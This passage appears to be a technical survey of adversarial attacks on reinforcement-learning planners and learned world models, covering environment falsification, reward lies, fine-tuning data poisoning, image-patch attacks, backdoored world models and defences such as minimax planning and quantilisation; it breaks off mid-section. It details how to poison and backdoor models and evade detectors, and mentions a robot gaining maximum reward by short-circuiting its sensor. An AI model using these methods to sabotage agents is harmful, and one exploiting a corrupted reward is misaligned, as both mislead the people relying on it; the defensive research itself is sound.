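In the second test, the adversary changed the wind in a simulated moon landing to try to make the spacecraft hover near a flag instead of landing. Two common deep learning algorithms adopted paths at least 90 per cent similar to the adversary's target path after two or three changes of wind, and a simpler algorithm did so after ten. The adversary's network computed the similarity score, so it is less direct evidence than the count of target actions in the grid.

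"Unknown" here means that the adversary starts without a model. It trains on substitute victims in the same environment before the attack, and learning the attack on the grid took about 23 hours on one graphics processor. This training might be feasible for an attacker who can alter a company's simulator, but not for one who can alter a real hillside only once.

### When the planner suspects an attack

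Xu and colleagues assume that the victim never notices the falsification. But if the adversary always falsifies the environment in the same way, a suspicious planner might work out the true environment from the false one. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Lu, Lai and Xu (2025) prevent this by randomizing the falsification.

In one example, a country sends probing drones to find out whether its opponent has a strong air defence system, which it initially considers 50 per cent likely. The opponent in effect tosses a coin to decide whether to use air defences against all the probes or none of them, regardless of whether it has a strong system. (If it doesn't, it may have to borrow one.) The probes therefore reveal nothing about the opponent's defences, even to a planner that knows the opponent is choosing this way.

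Suppose there are finitely many possible environments, each with a different best policy, and using any other policy costs the planner at least ε. Lu and colleagues prove that the planner's expected loss is then at least

ε × P_e,

where P_e is the probability that its best guess about the environment is wrong. In the drone example P_e is 0.5, so the loss is at least ε/2, whatever defence the planner uses. If the planner had initially been 90 per cent sure of the answer, the guaranteed loss would be only 0.1ε. The attack is "invincible" in the sense that the planner cannot extract information that is not there, but it leaves a fully informed sceptic no worse off than if it had never sent the probes.

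An adversary can also randomize without knowing the transitions by shuffling the labels of the states the planner observes during training. This is less secure if the planner has the reward for each true state and still receives accurate rewards, because it can then recognize states that have distinctive rewards.

### Acting through another agent

An adversary that controls neither the rewards nor the physical environment may still control another agent in that environment. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an adversary that changes the behaviour of the victim's "peer" during training, so that the victim learns its best response to the altered peer. The adversary's objective penalises the distance between the peer's new policy and its usual one, since a large departure would look suspicious.

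In the simplest example, the peer chooses *a* or *b*, and the victim chooses *a*, *b* or nothing. The victim gets 1 for matching the peer, *r* for doing nothing and 0 otherwise. The peer normally plays *a*, so the victim does too. The adversary wants the victim to do nothing.

Suppose the reward r for doing nothing is 0.6 and the adversary wants a margin of 0.05. If the peer plays a with probability p, matching a is worth p and matching b is worth 1 − p. Both must be at most 0.55, so p must be between 0.45 and 0.55. The smallest change sets p to 0.55, which shifts 0.45 of probability from a to b. The peer must randomize, because the victim could match any fixed choice. If r is 0.5 or less, the attack is impossible, since one of the two matching actions is always worth at least 0.5. A reward-poisoning adversary could succeed for any r by raising the reward for doing nothing to 1.05.

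Mohammadi and colleagues prove that, with more than one state, even deciding whether any behaviour by the peer would work is NP-hard. This is because the peer's actions affect both the victim's rewards and which states the victim reaches. If they affect only the rewards, the adversary can find the optimal attack efficiently, under a condition on which states the victim visits.

One algorithm for the general case repeatedly makes small changes to the peer's policy, treating the frequency of each state as fixed during each change. It requires a full model of the environment and the victim's rewards. Mohammadi and colleagues tested it on a navigation task with nine states and on a warehouse task where the victim orders stock and the adversary controls customer demand. The algorithm found lower-cost attacks than simpler methods did. The cost rose when the victim was further from optimal or when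 the adversary controlled the peer for only part of the time, and in some cases no method found a working attack. The one-step example shows why partial control matters, since the adversary must control the peer at least 45 per cent of the time to bring p down to 0.55.

A second algorithm uses neural networks and needs no model of the environment. It trains the peer against a simulated victim, so the adversary must still be able to observe or reproduce the victim's rewards. The algorithm was tested on two tasks where the victim tries to reach a location and the peer can get in the way. It usually came closer to the target behaviour than fixed peer strategies did, provided that it gave enough weight to success over stealth.

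### Lying about one's own reward

The adversary may also be another player who changes only what the victim believes about the adversary's reward. *Inception* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies this attack in Markov games, which are MDPs where the rewards and the next state depend on the actions of several players. The victim knows its own reward but has only a false version of the adversary's, perhaps from planted news stories. It predicts what a rational player with that false reward would do, then plans its best response.

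The table shows a one-step example. The first number in each cell is the victim's reward and the second is the attacker's.

| Victim's action | Attacker plays left | Attacker plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the victim knows these rewards, it expects the attacker to play left and so plays down. The victim gets 1 and the attacker gets 0. If the attacker instead convinces the victim that the attacker prefers right, the victim plays up, expecting to get 1. The attacker then plays left and gets 5, and the victim gets 0.

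A longer game has infinitely many possible false rewards. McMahan and colleagues make the search manageable by considering only those that give the attacker a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the victim does. A victim that assumes the attacker is rational will expect it to follow that strategy, so the attacker only has to choose which strategy to fake. It works backwards from the last step. In each state, it tries each action it could pretend to favour, calculates the victim's best response, and finds its own best reply. This takes polynomial time, but a false reward outside this class might work even better.

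The attacker must know the transitions, the victim's reward and how the victim forms its beliefs. McMahan and colleagues prove their results but report no experiments. Their victim never revises its beliefs during the game, although the attacker's first unexpected move would be good evidence of a lie.

A victim can protect itself by ignoring the claim and choosing the policy with the best worst case. In the example, it would play up and down with equal probability, which guarantees an average of 0.5. That is more than the 0 it gets when deceived but half of what it would get if it knew the truth. The attacker still gains from knowing the victim's reward, because it can predict this cautious policy and play left for an average of 2.5.

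## Attacks on planners that use learned world models

Most of the planners discussed so far use a hand-written model, but many robots and game-playing agents learn theirs from data. An adversary who can influence the learned model or its inputs can change the agent's plans without changing the real reward or environment.

### The parts of a world-model planner

TD-MPC2, an agent for controlling simulated robots, is a common test subject. Its encoder, a neural network, compresses the current observation into a list of numbers called the latent state. The agent then chooses an action as follows:

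1. It proposes a few hundred short action sequences, some from a learned policy and the rest at random.
2. It simulates each sequence in the world model, using each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction.
3. It scores each sequence by adding the discounted predicted rewards to an estimated value for the last predicted state.
4. It proposes new sequences similar to the best ones, repeats this several times, and carries out only the first action of the winner.

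It then observes the environment and plans again, so a bad prediction need not affect its behaviour for long.

DINO-WM and LeWorldModel have no reward function and instead score a sequence of actions by how close its last predicted latent state is to the latent state of a picture of the goal. DreamerV3 simulates futures during training to improve a policy, which later picks actions without comparing candidate sequences.

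An adversary can corrupt the model's predicted transitions, its predicted rewards or the ranking of candidate plans. Suppose the warehouse cart plans with a learned model that values the corridor at 9 and the ramp at 6, so the cart takes the corridor. The cart switches to the ramp if the adversary lowers the predicted chance that the onward move reaches the main store below two-thirds, with no reward if the move fails. It also switches if the adversary lowers the predicted reward at the store below 6.67. Even if the model is sound, the adversary can alter the cart's camera image so that the ramp scores higher than the corridor.

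The search can make a model's errors more harmful. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a planner favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A planner may therefore choose an action because of one false prediction of a high reward, even if the model is right nearly everywhere else. Testing the model's average accuracy may not reveal the problem. The survey describes an experiment by Lambert and colleagues in which changing the last layer of a pole-balancing model made control much worse without worsening the model's fit to validation data.

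### Poisoned fine-tuning data

The SWAAP attack, described in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), poisons a world model's fine-tuning data to corrupt the transitions it predicts. The paper considers a developer who trains a model on a million clean transitions and then fine-tunes it on 5,000 more. The adversary can change only the recorded next state, in up to 10 per cent of those 5,000 transitions. In the main experiments, the adversary also knows the model's weights and the fine-tuning method, and has a clean copy of the environment. These experiments alter latent states, not raw observations.

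This adversary cannot set the agent's policy directly. It needs a false model that is close to the true one but leads the planner to bad actions, and then data that will teach the agent approximately that model. Hu and colleagues point out that there may be no such model. By contrast, an adversary that can change rewards freely can always use the penalty formula. SWAAP also aims only to lower the agent's return, which is a more modest goal than imposing a target policy.

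On 12 simulated robot tasks, SWAAP reduced TD-MPC2's return by 4 to 25 per cent, and by 13 per cent on average. Since the attack has no trigger, it reduces performance in normal operation. Overwriting the victim's model with the false one reduced the return by 39 per cent on average, so the poisoned data caused much less damage than the false model could have. A cruder version of the attack, which used a randomly distorted model as its target, reduced the return by 7 per cent on average but did more damage than SWAAP on two of the tasks.

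Those results come from settings that favour concealment. With less emphasis on concealment, the return for a walking humanoid fell from 866 to 521, although it varied widely between episodes. Poisoning 1 per cent of the data instead of 10 per cent lowered the return only to 844. Clean data also weakened the attack, and the return was 679 when the same 500 poisoned transitions were part of a set of 25,000.

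Hu and colleagues tested two defences:

- **Screening the data.** A detector added up the differences between the recorded next states and a clean model's predictions. On a pushing task, it flagged 40 per cent of the trajectories from an aggressive attack, with false alarms on 6 per cent of clean ones. Against the stealthier setting it flagged only 8 per cent, barely more than the false alarms.
- **Discarding surprising data.** A method called TRIM dropped the 20 per cent of transitions that fitted the model worst. This made the attack stronger, and the humanoid's return fell from 521 to 183. Hu and colleagues suspect that TRIM discarded clean transitions and kept poisoned ones.

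The poisoned model's prediction errors during use were more noticeable. On the pushing task, they rose from 8 to 17 per cent. A monitor might detect such a change, but only after the agent had begun to act on the poisoned model.

### How errors grow with the planning horizon

A small error can compound because each prediction is the input to the next. If a model overestimates an object's speed by 5 per cent at every step, the predicted speed is 16 per cent too high after three steps and 165 per cent too high after 20. Hu and colleagues varied the planning horizon on the humanoid task. The table shows the returns when the planner compared 1,024 candidates.

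| Steps planned ahead | Return with clean data | Return with poisoned data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 875 | 656 | 25% |
| 6 | 812 | 87 | 89% |
| 9 | 385 | 75 | 81% |

The attack did far more damage at six steps than at three, as expected if errors compound. But the clean planner also got worse, probably in part because 1,024 candidates cover the possible nine-step plans much less thoroughly than the three-step ones. The experiment does not separate these two effects, and each figure is an average of only ten episodes.

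Shortening the horizon is therefore a partial defence, at the price of relying more on the estimated value of the last state.

### Disturbing the ranking of imagined futures

*TRAP* (Duan, Zhang and Luo, 2026) attacks a planner while it is running, without changing its model. The adversary places a small patch on the images the agent receives. It designs the patch to lower the scores of the most promising imagined futures, because a planner's choice depends on the few top-ranked candidates. The adversary needs full access to the model and to the policy or planner, a few recorded episodes, and a way to alter the images. Performance is normal whenever the patch is absent. Duan and colleagues call the attack a backdoor, but nothing is hidden in the model.

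The table compares the patch with a random one of the same size and strength.

| Agent | Task | Loss of return, random patch | Loss of return, TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Crafter (a survival game) | 0% | 63% |
| DreamerV3 | Humanoid walking | 3% | 70% |
| DreamerV3 | Cheetah running | 0% | 23% |
| DreamerV3 | Walker walking | 0% | 19% |
| DreamerV3 | Dog running | 0% | 10% |
| DreamerV3 | Four Atari games | 90–152% | 93–165% |
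| TD-MPC2 | Hopper hopping | 51% | 100% |
| TD-MPC2 | Cheetah running | 9% | 98% |
| TD-MPC2 | Walker walking | 2% | 92% |

The losses above 100 per cent are from Pong, where the score became negative. The Atari results are weak evidence for TRAP, since a random patch was enough to ruin the agent's play. On the other tasks, the design of the patch clearly mattered.

It is less certain that the patch works by changing the ranking. Duan and colleagues show that it reorders the imagined futures and that the attack loses nearly all its effect if the patch is not aimed at the top candidates. However, DreamerV3 does not rank candidates when it acts, and the patch could harm it by distorting the latent state its policy relies on. TD-MPC2, which does rank candidates, lost far more performance on the two tasks they shared, but the agents differ in many other ways. Wang and colleagues likewise caution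 that designing an attack around the ranking does not prove that the ranking caused the failure.

Duan and colleagues tried four simple image filters as defences, but none stopped the attack. Gaussian smoothing noticeably reduced the loss of return, median filtering and JPEG compression reduced it moderately, and lowering the colour depth had little effect.

Corrupting a world model's predictions is easier than making it predict a future the attacker has chosen. Chen, Ji and Guo (2026), in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, altered the camera images of robots that predict the near future before they act. They could easily make the predictions wrong, but when they tried to make a robot predict a different scene, the decoded images still showed the original one in all eight attempts. A detector that checked whether the predictions looked natural for the model caught the corrupted ones, and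 an attacker could evade it only by giving up most of the corruption.

Chen and colleagues also found that a small change to the images cut one planner's success rate from 55 to 5 per cent, while a much larger change barely affected a robot that used its predictions only as one input to a policy. The two systems were different, and the planner's result comes from 20 attempts at a single task.

### Backdoored world models

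An adversary who trains the model has more control. In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) study a supplier who publishes a world model with a hidden backdoor. The model works normally until a particular object appears in view, then leads the agent to take an action the supplier chose. The supplier controls the model's training and knows, but does not change, the policy or planner that will use it. After release, the supplier only has to place the object in the scene.

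The tests covered eight simulated tasks, six of them for TD-MPC2. The object was visible for about 16 per cent of each episode. The table gives the average distance between the agent's action and the target action (zero is a perfect match) and the loss of task performance. Each range covers the averages for each benchmark.

| Agent | Distance, clean model | Distance, object visible | Distance, object gone | Loss of task performance |
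|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.91–1.17 | 0.03–0.32 | 0.02–0.31 | 45–55% |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.93–1.19 | 0.03–0.32 | 0.01–0.38 | 47–90% |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.75–1.02 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.70–0.98 | 6–45% |

When the object was absent, the agents kept at least 98.8 per cent of their normal return, so a buyer who tested only ordinary performance would probably not notice anything wrong.

DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer carry a memory from step to step, and the effect persisted after the object was gone. TD-MPC2 makes a new plan from a few recent observations, so it soon recovered. But when the object stayed in view for a whole episode, TD-MPC2 lost 99.8 per cent of its return on the one task tested.

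The task performance figures are rough because each condition had only ten episodes. On two benchmarks, a clean R2-Dreamer also lost 20 to 25 per cent when the object appeared. The distances are more reliable evidence of control. The target was a single constant action, which is much simpler than a policy that depends on the state.

Huang and colleagues describe the attack as steering the agent's imagination. This description fits TD-MPC2, where the backdoor changes the scores of simulated sequences. In the other two agents, the training signal for the backdoor acts on the latent state that the model infers from the agent's observations, and the policy responds directly to that state. These agents may therefore take the target action without simulating any future.

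Huang and colleagues adapted three existing defences and tested them on DreamerV3 in one task, where the attack had cost 50 per cent of the return:

- **Fine-Pruning** removes neurons that are inactive on clean data and then retrains the model. It cut the loss to 28 per cent and weakened the effect after the object had gone, but the agent still took the target action while the object was visible. Normal return fell by 6 per cent.
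- **SHINE** looks for the features that explain the triggered behaviour and retrains the agent to ignore them. The attack remained as strong as before, and normal return fell by a third.
- **Neural Cleanse** tries to reconstruct the trigger and filter it out. It made almost no difference to the attack or to normal performance.

### Comparison with changing the reward

Huang and colleagues also tried corrupting only the predicted reward by training the model to predict a high reward for the target action whenever the object was visible. This gave them little control. The distance to the target action stayed between 0.74 and 1.12, not much better than with a clean model.

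This result does not mean that reward attacks are weak in general. The policies of DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer were already fixed and do not use predicted rewards to choose actions. TD-MPC2 does use them, but its estimate of long-term value may outweigh them. If every step earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the total discounted return is 100, and the first three rewards contribute about 3 of that.

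The outcome differs when the agent computes its policy after the rewards have changed. Wang and colleagues describe a 2019 attack by Yuzhe Ma and colleagues on agents that learn a model from recorded data. The adversary changed only the recorded rewards, and the agents adopted the adversary's target policy even though they still predicted transitions correctly.

When a planner is given its goal as an image, altering the image has the same effect as altering the reward. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LeWorldModel with changes to the goal image that were too small to see. The changes reduced the planner's success rate at pushing a block into position from 87 to 32 per cent, while random noise twice as large did no harm. The planner still predicted the results of its actions correctly, but it pushed the block towards the wrong place. LeWorldModel's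 "surprise" monitor, which compares predictions with observations, cannot detect this attack because the model never predicts the goal image.

### How much the adversary must know

Nearly all of this evidence comes from attacks that require access to the model. TRAP requires access to the whole agent, TrojanWorld requires control of the training, and the main SWAAP experiments require the weights. Bhosikar and colleagues' adversary needs only the encoder and a way to render a false scene. Duan and colleagues argue that full access is realistic for open-source systems, where anyone can download the model. In that case, the information the adversary lacks is mostly about the deployment, such as the task or any later fine-tuning.

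Hu and colleagues ran one preliminary test of this kind. The adversary prepared its poisoned data using a model trained on a single task, without knowing the victim's exact weights or what the victim would be used for. The victim was a larger model with a different encoder, trained on many tasks. Its return fell by 19 per cent on the task the adversary had used and by 18 per cent on another, but returns varied so much between episodes that these figures are imprecise. The test also used the aggressive setting that the data screen had detected best.

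Some attacks rely on repeated queries instead of knowledge of the model. BadWAM (Wang and colleagues) uses a robot's predictions and actions and makes 17 queries for each step it attacks. It caused simulated tasks to fail while leaving the predicted futures almost unchanged. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for damaging image changes on 46 tasks. One of its methods, Square Attack, needs only the victim's outputs. But the system uses the agent's latent states to decide where to start searching, so its results do not show what an attacker without access to those states could achieve.

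## Planning with a reward that may have been tampered with

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues showed that some environments resist attack because of their structure. Some agents can also conceal their reward, which makes it harder for an adversary to target. Other agents have to plan with a reward that may be false. They cannot detect tampering from the reward function alone, because any reward function could be the true one for some task. Each defence therefore assumes something about the adversary or the source of the reward, and the agent is vulnerable if that assumption is wrong.

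### Assuming that the attack was the cheapest one

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) assumes that the adversary made the smallest change to the rewards that would achieve its goal. As with the penalty formula, the target policy must outperform the others by a margin of ε, but the size of the change is now measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to the rewards. The agent knows the transitions and sees the whole poisoned reward function before it plans.

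Such an attack leaves a trace. Any rival policy the adversary had to push down ends up exactly ε below the target policy, because the adversary has no reason to push it further. Banihashem and colleagues illustrate this with a single state and seven actions, where the adversary has to change three rewards to make action 4 the best by a margin of 1.

| Action | True reward | Poisoned reward |
|---|---|---|
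| 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 (target) | 3 | 8 |
| 7 | 9 | 7 |

The agent sees only the last column. Actions 1 and 7 are both exactly 1 behind action 4, so the agent suspects that the adversary lowered them and raised action 4. In the attack that changes the rewards least, the amount added to action 4 equals the total taken from actions 1 and 7. The true rewards of actions 1 and 7 are therefore at least 7, that of action 4 is at most 8, and the three add up to 22. If the agent picks one of the three at random, it earns 22/3 on average, or about 7.3, however the 22 is divided among them. If it takes action 4, it earns 3, and it had no way to rule out a much lower reward.

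The same reasoning works in an MDP with many states. The suspects are now the target policy's single-state neighbours that are exactly ε behind it. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the true reward function must have the form

true reward = poisoned reward + Σ α × (neighbour's occupancy − target's occupancy)

where the sum runs over the suspects and each α is an unknown number that is zero or more. Since scores are linear in the reward, a policy's true score is its poisoned score plus α times an "overlap" for each suspect, which measures how much more the policy's occupancy resembles the neighbour's than the target's. If no overlap is negative, the true score is at least as high as the poisoned score.

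The defence is a linear program that finds the occupancy measure with the highest poisoned score among those with no negative overlap. The resulting policy has the best worst case of any policy, and the agent can calculate a lower bound on its true score without knowing the true reward. For a chain of 100 states, the defence took 1.8 seconds to compute and the attack took 0.13 seconds.

On the four-state chain that Rakhsha and colleagues used, the best policy's true score is 0.34 and the target policy's is −0.42. The defence scored 0.03. It followed the target policy in three states, but in the fourth it took the opposite action 94 per cent of the time. Banihashem and colleagues also tested a grid with 18 cells, where the reward is −10 for entering a grey cell, −1 for entering a white one and 2 for reaching the goal. The best policy on this grid scores −0.70 and the target policy −1.75. The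 defence did clearly better than the target policy, provided the agent had not underestimated the margin.

The guarantee covers the policy's worst case, not how it compares with adopting the adversary's target policy. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) made that comparison in an earlier version of the paper. If actions hardly affect which states come next, the defence removes roughly half of the loss that the attack causes, as long as its policy also scores well under the poisoned reward. In other environments, the defence can backfire. Whenever its policy overlaps less with some suspect than the target policy does, there are possible true rewards under which the target policy would have been better by an arbitrarily large margin.

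### Guessing the margin

An agent rarely knows ε, so it has to choose an upper limit for it. If the limit is high enough, the agent does as well as if it had known ε, because it can infer ε from the smallest gap in the poisoned rewards. If the limit is too low, the agent finds nothing suspicious and adopts the target policy, so the defence has no effect.

A high limit can lead the agent to choose worse actions when nobody has tampered with the reward. Suppose the agent sees the true rewards of 10 for action 1 and 9 for action 7. If it allows for margins of up to 2, it notices that action 7 is exactly 1 behind the best action and splits its choices between the two, which lowers its reward by 0.5 on average. An adversary that knows the agent's limit can also defeat the defence by choosing a larger margin, but this requires larger changes to the reward.

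### When the adversary overpays

An adversary with incomplete information may push the scaled margin above the agent's limit without meaning to. In the two-route example, the fully informed adversary lowered the reward for the first leg by 0.9, which gives a scaled margin of 0.01. The adversary that knew only the ranges lowered it by 1.55, which gives a margin of 0.075. An agent with a limit of 0.05 would suspect tampering in the first case but accept the reward as genuine in the second.

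With a higher limit, the agent would suspect the long route in both cases and take it 36 per cent of the time, for an expected reward of about 1.28. The short route is worth 1 and the long one 1.8. So when there is only one rival, an attacker who changes the reward more than necessary does little harm to the defence, because the attack looks like one that makes the smallest change needed for a larger margin.

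It does more harm when there are several rivals and the adversary is less sure about some than others. Suppose the adversary in the seven-action example lowers action 1 to 6 instead of 7, to be safe. Only action 7 is now at the smallest distance from the target, so the agent splits its choices between actions 4 and 7. It expects at least 7.5 but earns 6, so the guarantee fails. The agent never takes the best action, though it still earns twice what the target action would give.

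Banihashem and colleagues tested the defence with random noise, but not against an overpaying adversary. In one experiment, the adversary planned its attack using noisy rewards. In the other, noise added after the attack disturbed the exact gaps. The defence beat the target policy in both, but the noise after the attack did more damage because the agent missed some suspects. An overpaying adversary disturbs the gaps in a similar way. A looser test, which counted gaps within 0.1 of ε as suspicious, helped when there was noise but sometimes performed worse without it.

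A cruder defence, which does not depend on exact gaps, is to avoid the target action in every state. The agent needs to know only that the adversary minimized some standard measure of total change. Banihashem and colleagues show that the agent then scores at least as well under the true reward as under the poisoned one, because such an attack never raises the reward for a non-target action. This also holds for an adversary that changes rewards more than necessary but only lowers those for non-target actions, as U2 does. When the adversary lowers action 1 to 6, the agent takes action 7, expects at least 7 and earns 9. If there was no attack, however, the agent gives up the best action in every state.

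Both defences fail against an adversary that plants a decoy. If one of the other four actions had a true reward of 0, the adversary could raise its reward to 7 and lower those of actions 1 and 7 to 6. The linear program would split the agent's choices between the target and the decoy, for an average true reward of 1.5, and the cruder rule would always choose the decoy. Banihashem and colleagues prove that no policy has any guarantee if the adversary can have any cost function. The same is true in some environments if the adversary's cost depends only on the largest single change, since it can then change other rewards without raising that cost.

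These defences also need one fixed reward function to analyse. In the adaptive attacks by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker chooses each change based on the learner's current estimates, so the same action may earn different false rewards at different times. Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) address this problem in *Online defense strategies for reinforcement learning against adaptive reward poisoning*, where the defender must also act during learning.

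### Assuming that the true reward is in a known set

An agent that cannot infer how the adversary behaves may still know what the adversary can do. In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) consider a robot that crosses a building while an opponent tries to watch it with hidden cameras. The robot knows the building and where the cameras could be, and the cost of passing through each spot depends on how the cameras are arranged. The robot chooses its policy first, and the opponent then chooses the arrangement that is worst for that policy.

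The same approach works for a reward that may be false. Suppose the warehouse cart computes a value of 6 for the ramp and 9 for the corridor, and its model allows for the possibility that an adversary inflated one of the two by 5. The table shows what each plan would actually earn in each case.

| Plan | Ramp inflated | Corridor inflated | No tampering | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
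| Corridor | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Either, by the toss of a coin | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |

The minimax plan is the one with the best worst case. Here, that plan is to toss a coin, which guarantees an average of 5 even if the adversary knows that the cart will toss a coin, as long as the adversary doesn't know how it will land.

If nobody has tampered with the reward, the coin toss earns 7.5 instead of the corridor's 9, so the cart loses 1.5 by being cautious. The loss depends on how much the adversary could have changed. If it could have inflated a route by at most 2, the corridor would be worth at least 7, and the cart could take it and lose nothing. An agent whose set of possible rewards is much too wide gives up reward for protection it does not need, but it has no guarantee if the set leaves out the true reward.

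A larger MDP has far too many policies to list in a table. McMahan, Gordon and Blum avoid listing them by using the occupancy measure. Because a policy's cost is linear in its occupancy, the best cautious policy is the solution of a linear program:

minimize z, subject to (occupancy × cost) ≤ z for every possible cost function.

They also give a faster method that relies on an ordinary planner:

1. Start with any mixture of the possible cost functions.
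2. Use the planner to find the best policy against this mixture, and add it to a list.
3. Find the opponent's best mixture against the policies on the list, and return to step 2. Stop when the planner returns a policy that is already on the list.

A version that also builds up the list of cost functions gradually can handle cases such as two cameras with 100 possible positions, which give 4,950 arrangements. On the robot problem, these methods were at least ten times as fast as solving the linear program directly. In one test, the opponent had one camera with four possible positions and eight directions. The robot's best policy was to choose randomly among several paths to three goals, and the opponent's was mostly to choose randomly among four views.

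The main limitation is that the robot learns nothing about the costs on the way. If it could check whether a corridor was being watched before entering it, the minimax plan would be needlessly cautious. But to use such checks, the planner has to track what the robot knows as well as where it is, and McMahan, Gordon and Blum note that planning problems of this kind are hard to solve. Similarly, if an agent receives trustworthy information about its reward while it acts, the minimax plan is needlessly cautious, but a plan that uses the information is hard to find.

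### Assuming that an honest designer wrote the reward

The minimax cart treats every reward in its set as equally worth guarding against. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) instead ask which rewards the designer probably intended. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on maps whose only terrain is dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, for which the reward gives no sensible value.

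Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a path by numerical features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and a reward function by a weight for each feature. They then treat the stated reward as evidence:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour).

The "resulting behaviour" is what a robot would do in the designer's training environment if it followed the stated reward. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses this formula and Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each possible true reward is.

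Weights of −10 and +10 on lava would have produced the same behaviour on the lava-free maps, so the stated reward is no evidence for one over the other. If both are equally likely, the average weight is 0, and a robot that plans with the average may drive straight through lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample many possible weights and score each step of a path by the worst of them, which leads it to go around the lava.

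The tests used grids where 5 per cent of the cells were lava. Robots that treated the reward as evidence entered lava less often than robots that took it literally. The same was true in a harder test, where the robot had no feature for lava and saw only 50 numbers for each cell. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted cells into dirt, grass and target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

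This caution applies to everything new, so the robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. It could instead ask the designer, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend for future work.

The method can protect against some kinds of tampering. Suppose an adversary adds a large reward for a kind of terrain absent from the training maps. The addition would not have changed the robot's behaviour on those maps, so the robot has no reason to rely on it. This protection requires an accurate record of the training environment.

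But if the tampering does change behaviour in the training environment, the method makes matters worse, because it assumes that the designer is honest and fairly competent. For example, one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approximations amounts to solving the training task with the stated reward and then treating the result as if the designer had demonstrated it β times. If an adversary has poisoned the reward so that the short route looks best, the robot infers that the designer wanted the short route, and a higher β, which represents more trust in the designer, makes it more certain.

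### When any reward signal may be corrupt

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defines a corrupt reward MDP, in which each state has a true reward and a corruption function that turns it into the reward the agent observes. For example, a household robot may find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The definition makes no assumption about what causes the corruption, so it covers adversaries, software bugs and badly written rewards.

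They first prove that the problem is hopeless without further assumptions. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. (Regret here is the shortfall in true reward compared with an agent that knows the truth.)

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. Suppose the robot divides 100 steps between the shower and the kitchen, and observes a reward of 1 in both. In one world, the shower is truly worth 0 and the kitchen 1, and in the mirror world the values are swapped. The robot cannot tell from its observations which world it is in. If it spends x steps in the shower, its regret is x in the first world and 100 − x in the second, so its worst-case regret is at least 50, compared with 100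 for the worst possible robot.

Everitt and colleagues then suppose that the agent knows that some states are safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can never get trapped, can stay in any state, and has many states with a high true reward available. Even so, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can have nearly the worst possible regret when the state with the highest observed reward is corrupt.

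More surprisingly, the same is true of an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true one. Everitt and colleagues explain that such an agent explores, settles on the state that seems most likely to be good, and stays there. If it cannot find out which states are corrupt, that state is bad in some world consistent with its observations. Their construction needs only two corrupt states. The agent therefore also needs some way to check the evidence that the reward provides.

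In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by visiting it, so no other state can contradict a false claim. Everitt and colleagues recommend feedback that gives information about states other than the current one, and discuss three sources:

- the actions of a supervisor who knows the true reward
- stories, which convey what people value
- occasional careful human evaluations of a situation.

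Everitt and colleagues consider learning from stories or careful evaluations safer than learning from a supervisor's actions. A robot that has read many stories about showers has a reason to doubt its reward sensor before it steps into a shower. An agent that learns from a supervisor's actions might systematically misread an action in one state as a wish to stay there, and so overvalue that state just as an agent with a corrupted reward would.

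An adversary has more to falsify when there are several sources. If three independent sources report on every state and the adversary controls one, a majority vote still gives the right answer. But if all three rely on the same camera, the adversary only needs to attack the camera.

An agent with no other source of information about the reward can reduce its risk from corruption by optimizing less hard. Everitt and colleagues suggest "quantilisation", in which the agent chooses at random among options with a high observed reward instead of taking the one with the highest. Suppose 100 states have an observed reward of at least 0.9 and at most five of them are corrupt. A random choice among them then has an expected true reward of at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, whereas the state with the highest observed reward might have a true reward of 0. This works only if good options greatly outnumber corrupt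 ones, which they don't in the seven-action example, where the three highest rewards are corrupted.

### Training against a simulated adversary

A designer who expects a certain kind of attack can also train the agent against it. *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning Recover From Reward Poisoning Attacks?* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) does this for DPT, an in-context learner that predicts the best next action from the steps and rewards recorded in its input.

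The AT-DPT method trains the agent and a set of adversaries together. It begins with 200 tasks, each with its own adversary. In every round, the agent acts while the adversaries falsify some of its rewards. Each adversary then learns to reduce the agent's true reward further, and the agent learns to predict the best action under the true rewards from the falsified record. The designer must know the best actions and have access to clean versions of the tasks.

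The first tests used bandits with five arms, whose average rewards lay between 0 and 1. The adversary could falsify 40 per cent of the rewards, and its budget was large enough to change an arm's reward by more than 1. The table shows total regret over 500 steps, so lower is better. Thompson sampling is a standard bandit algorithm, and crUCB is one built to withstand corrupted rewards.

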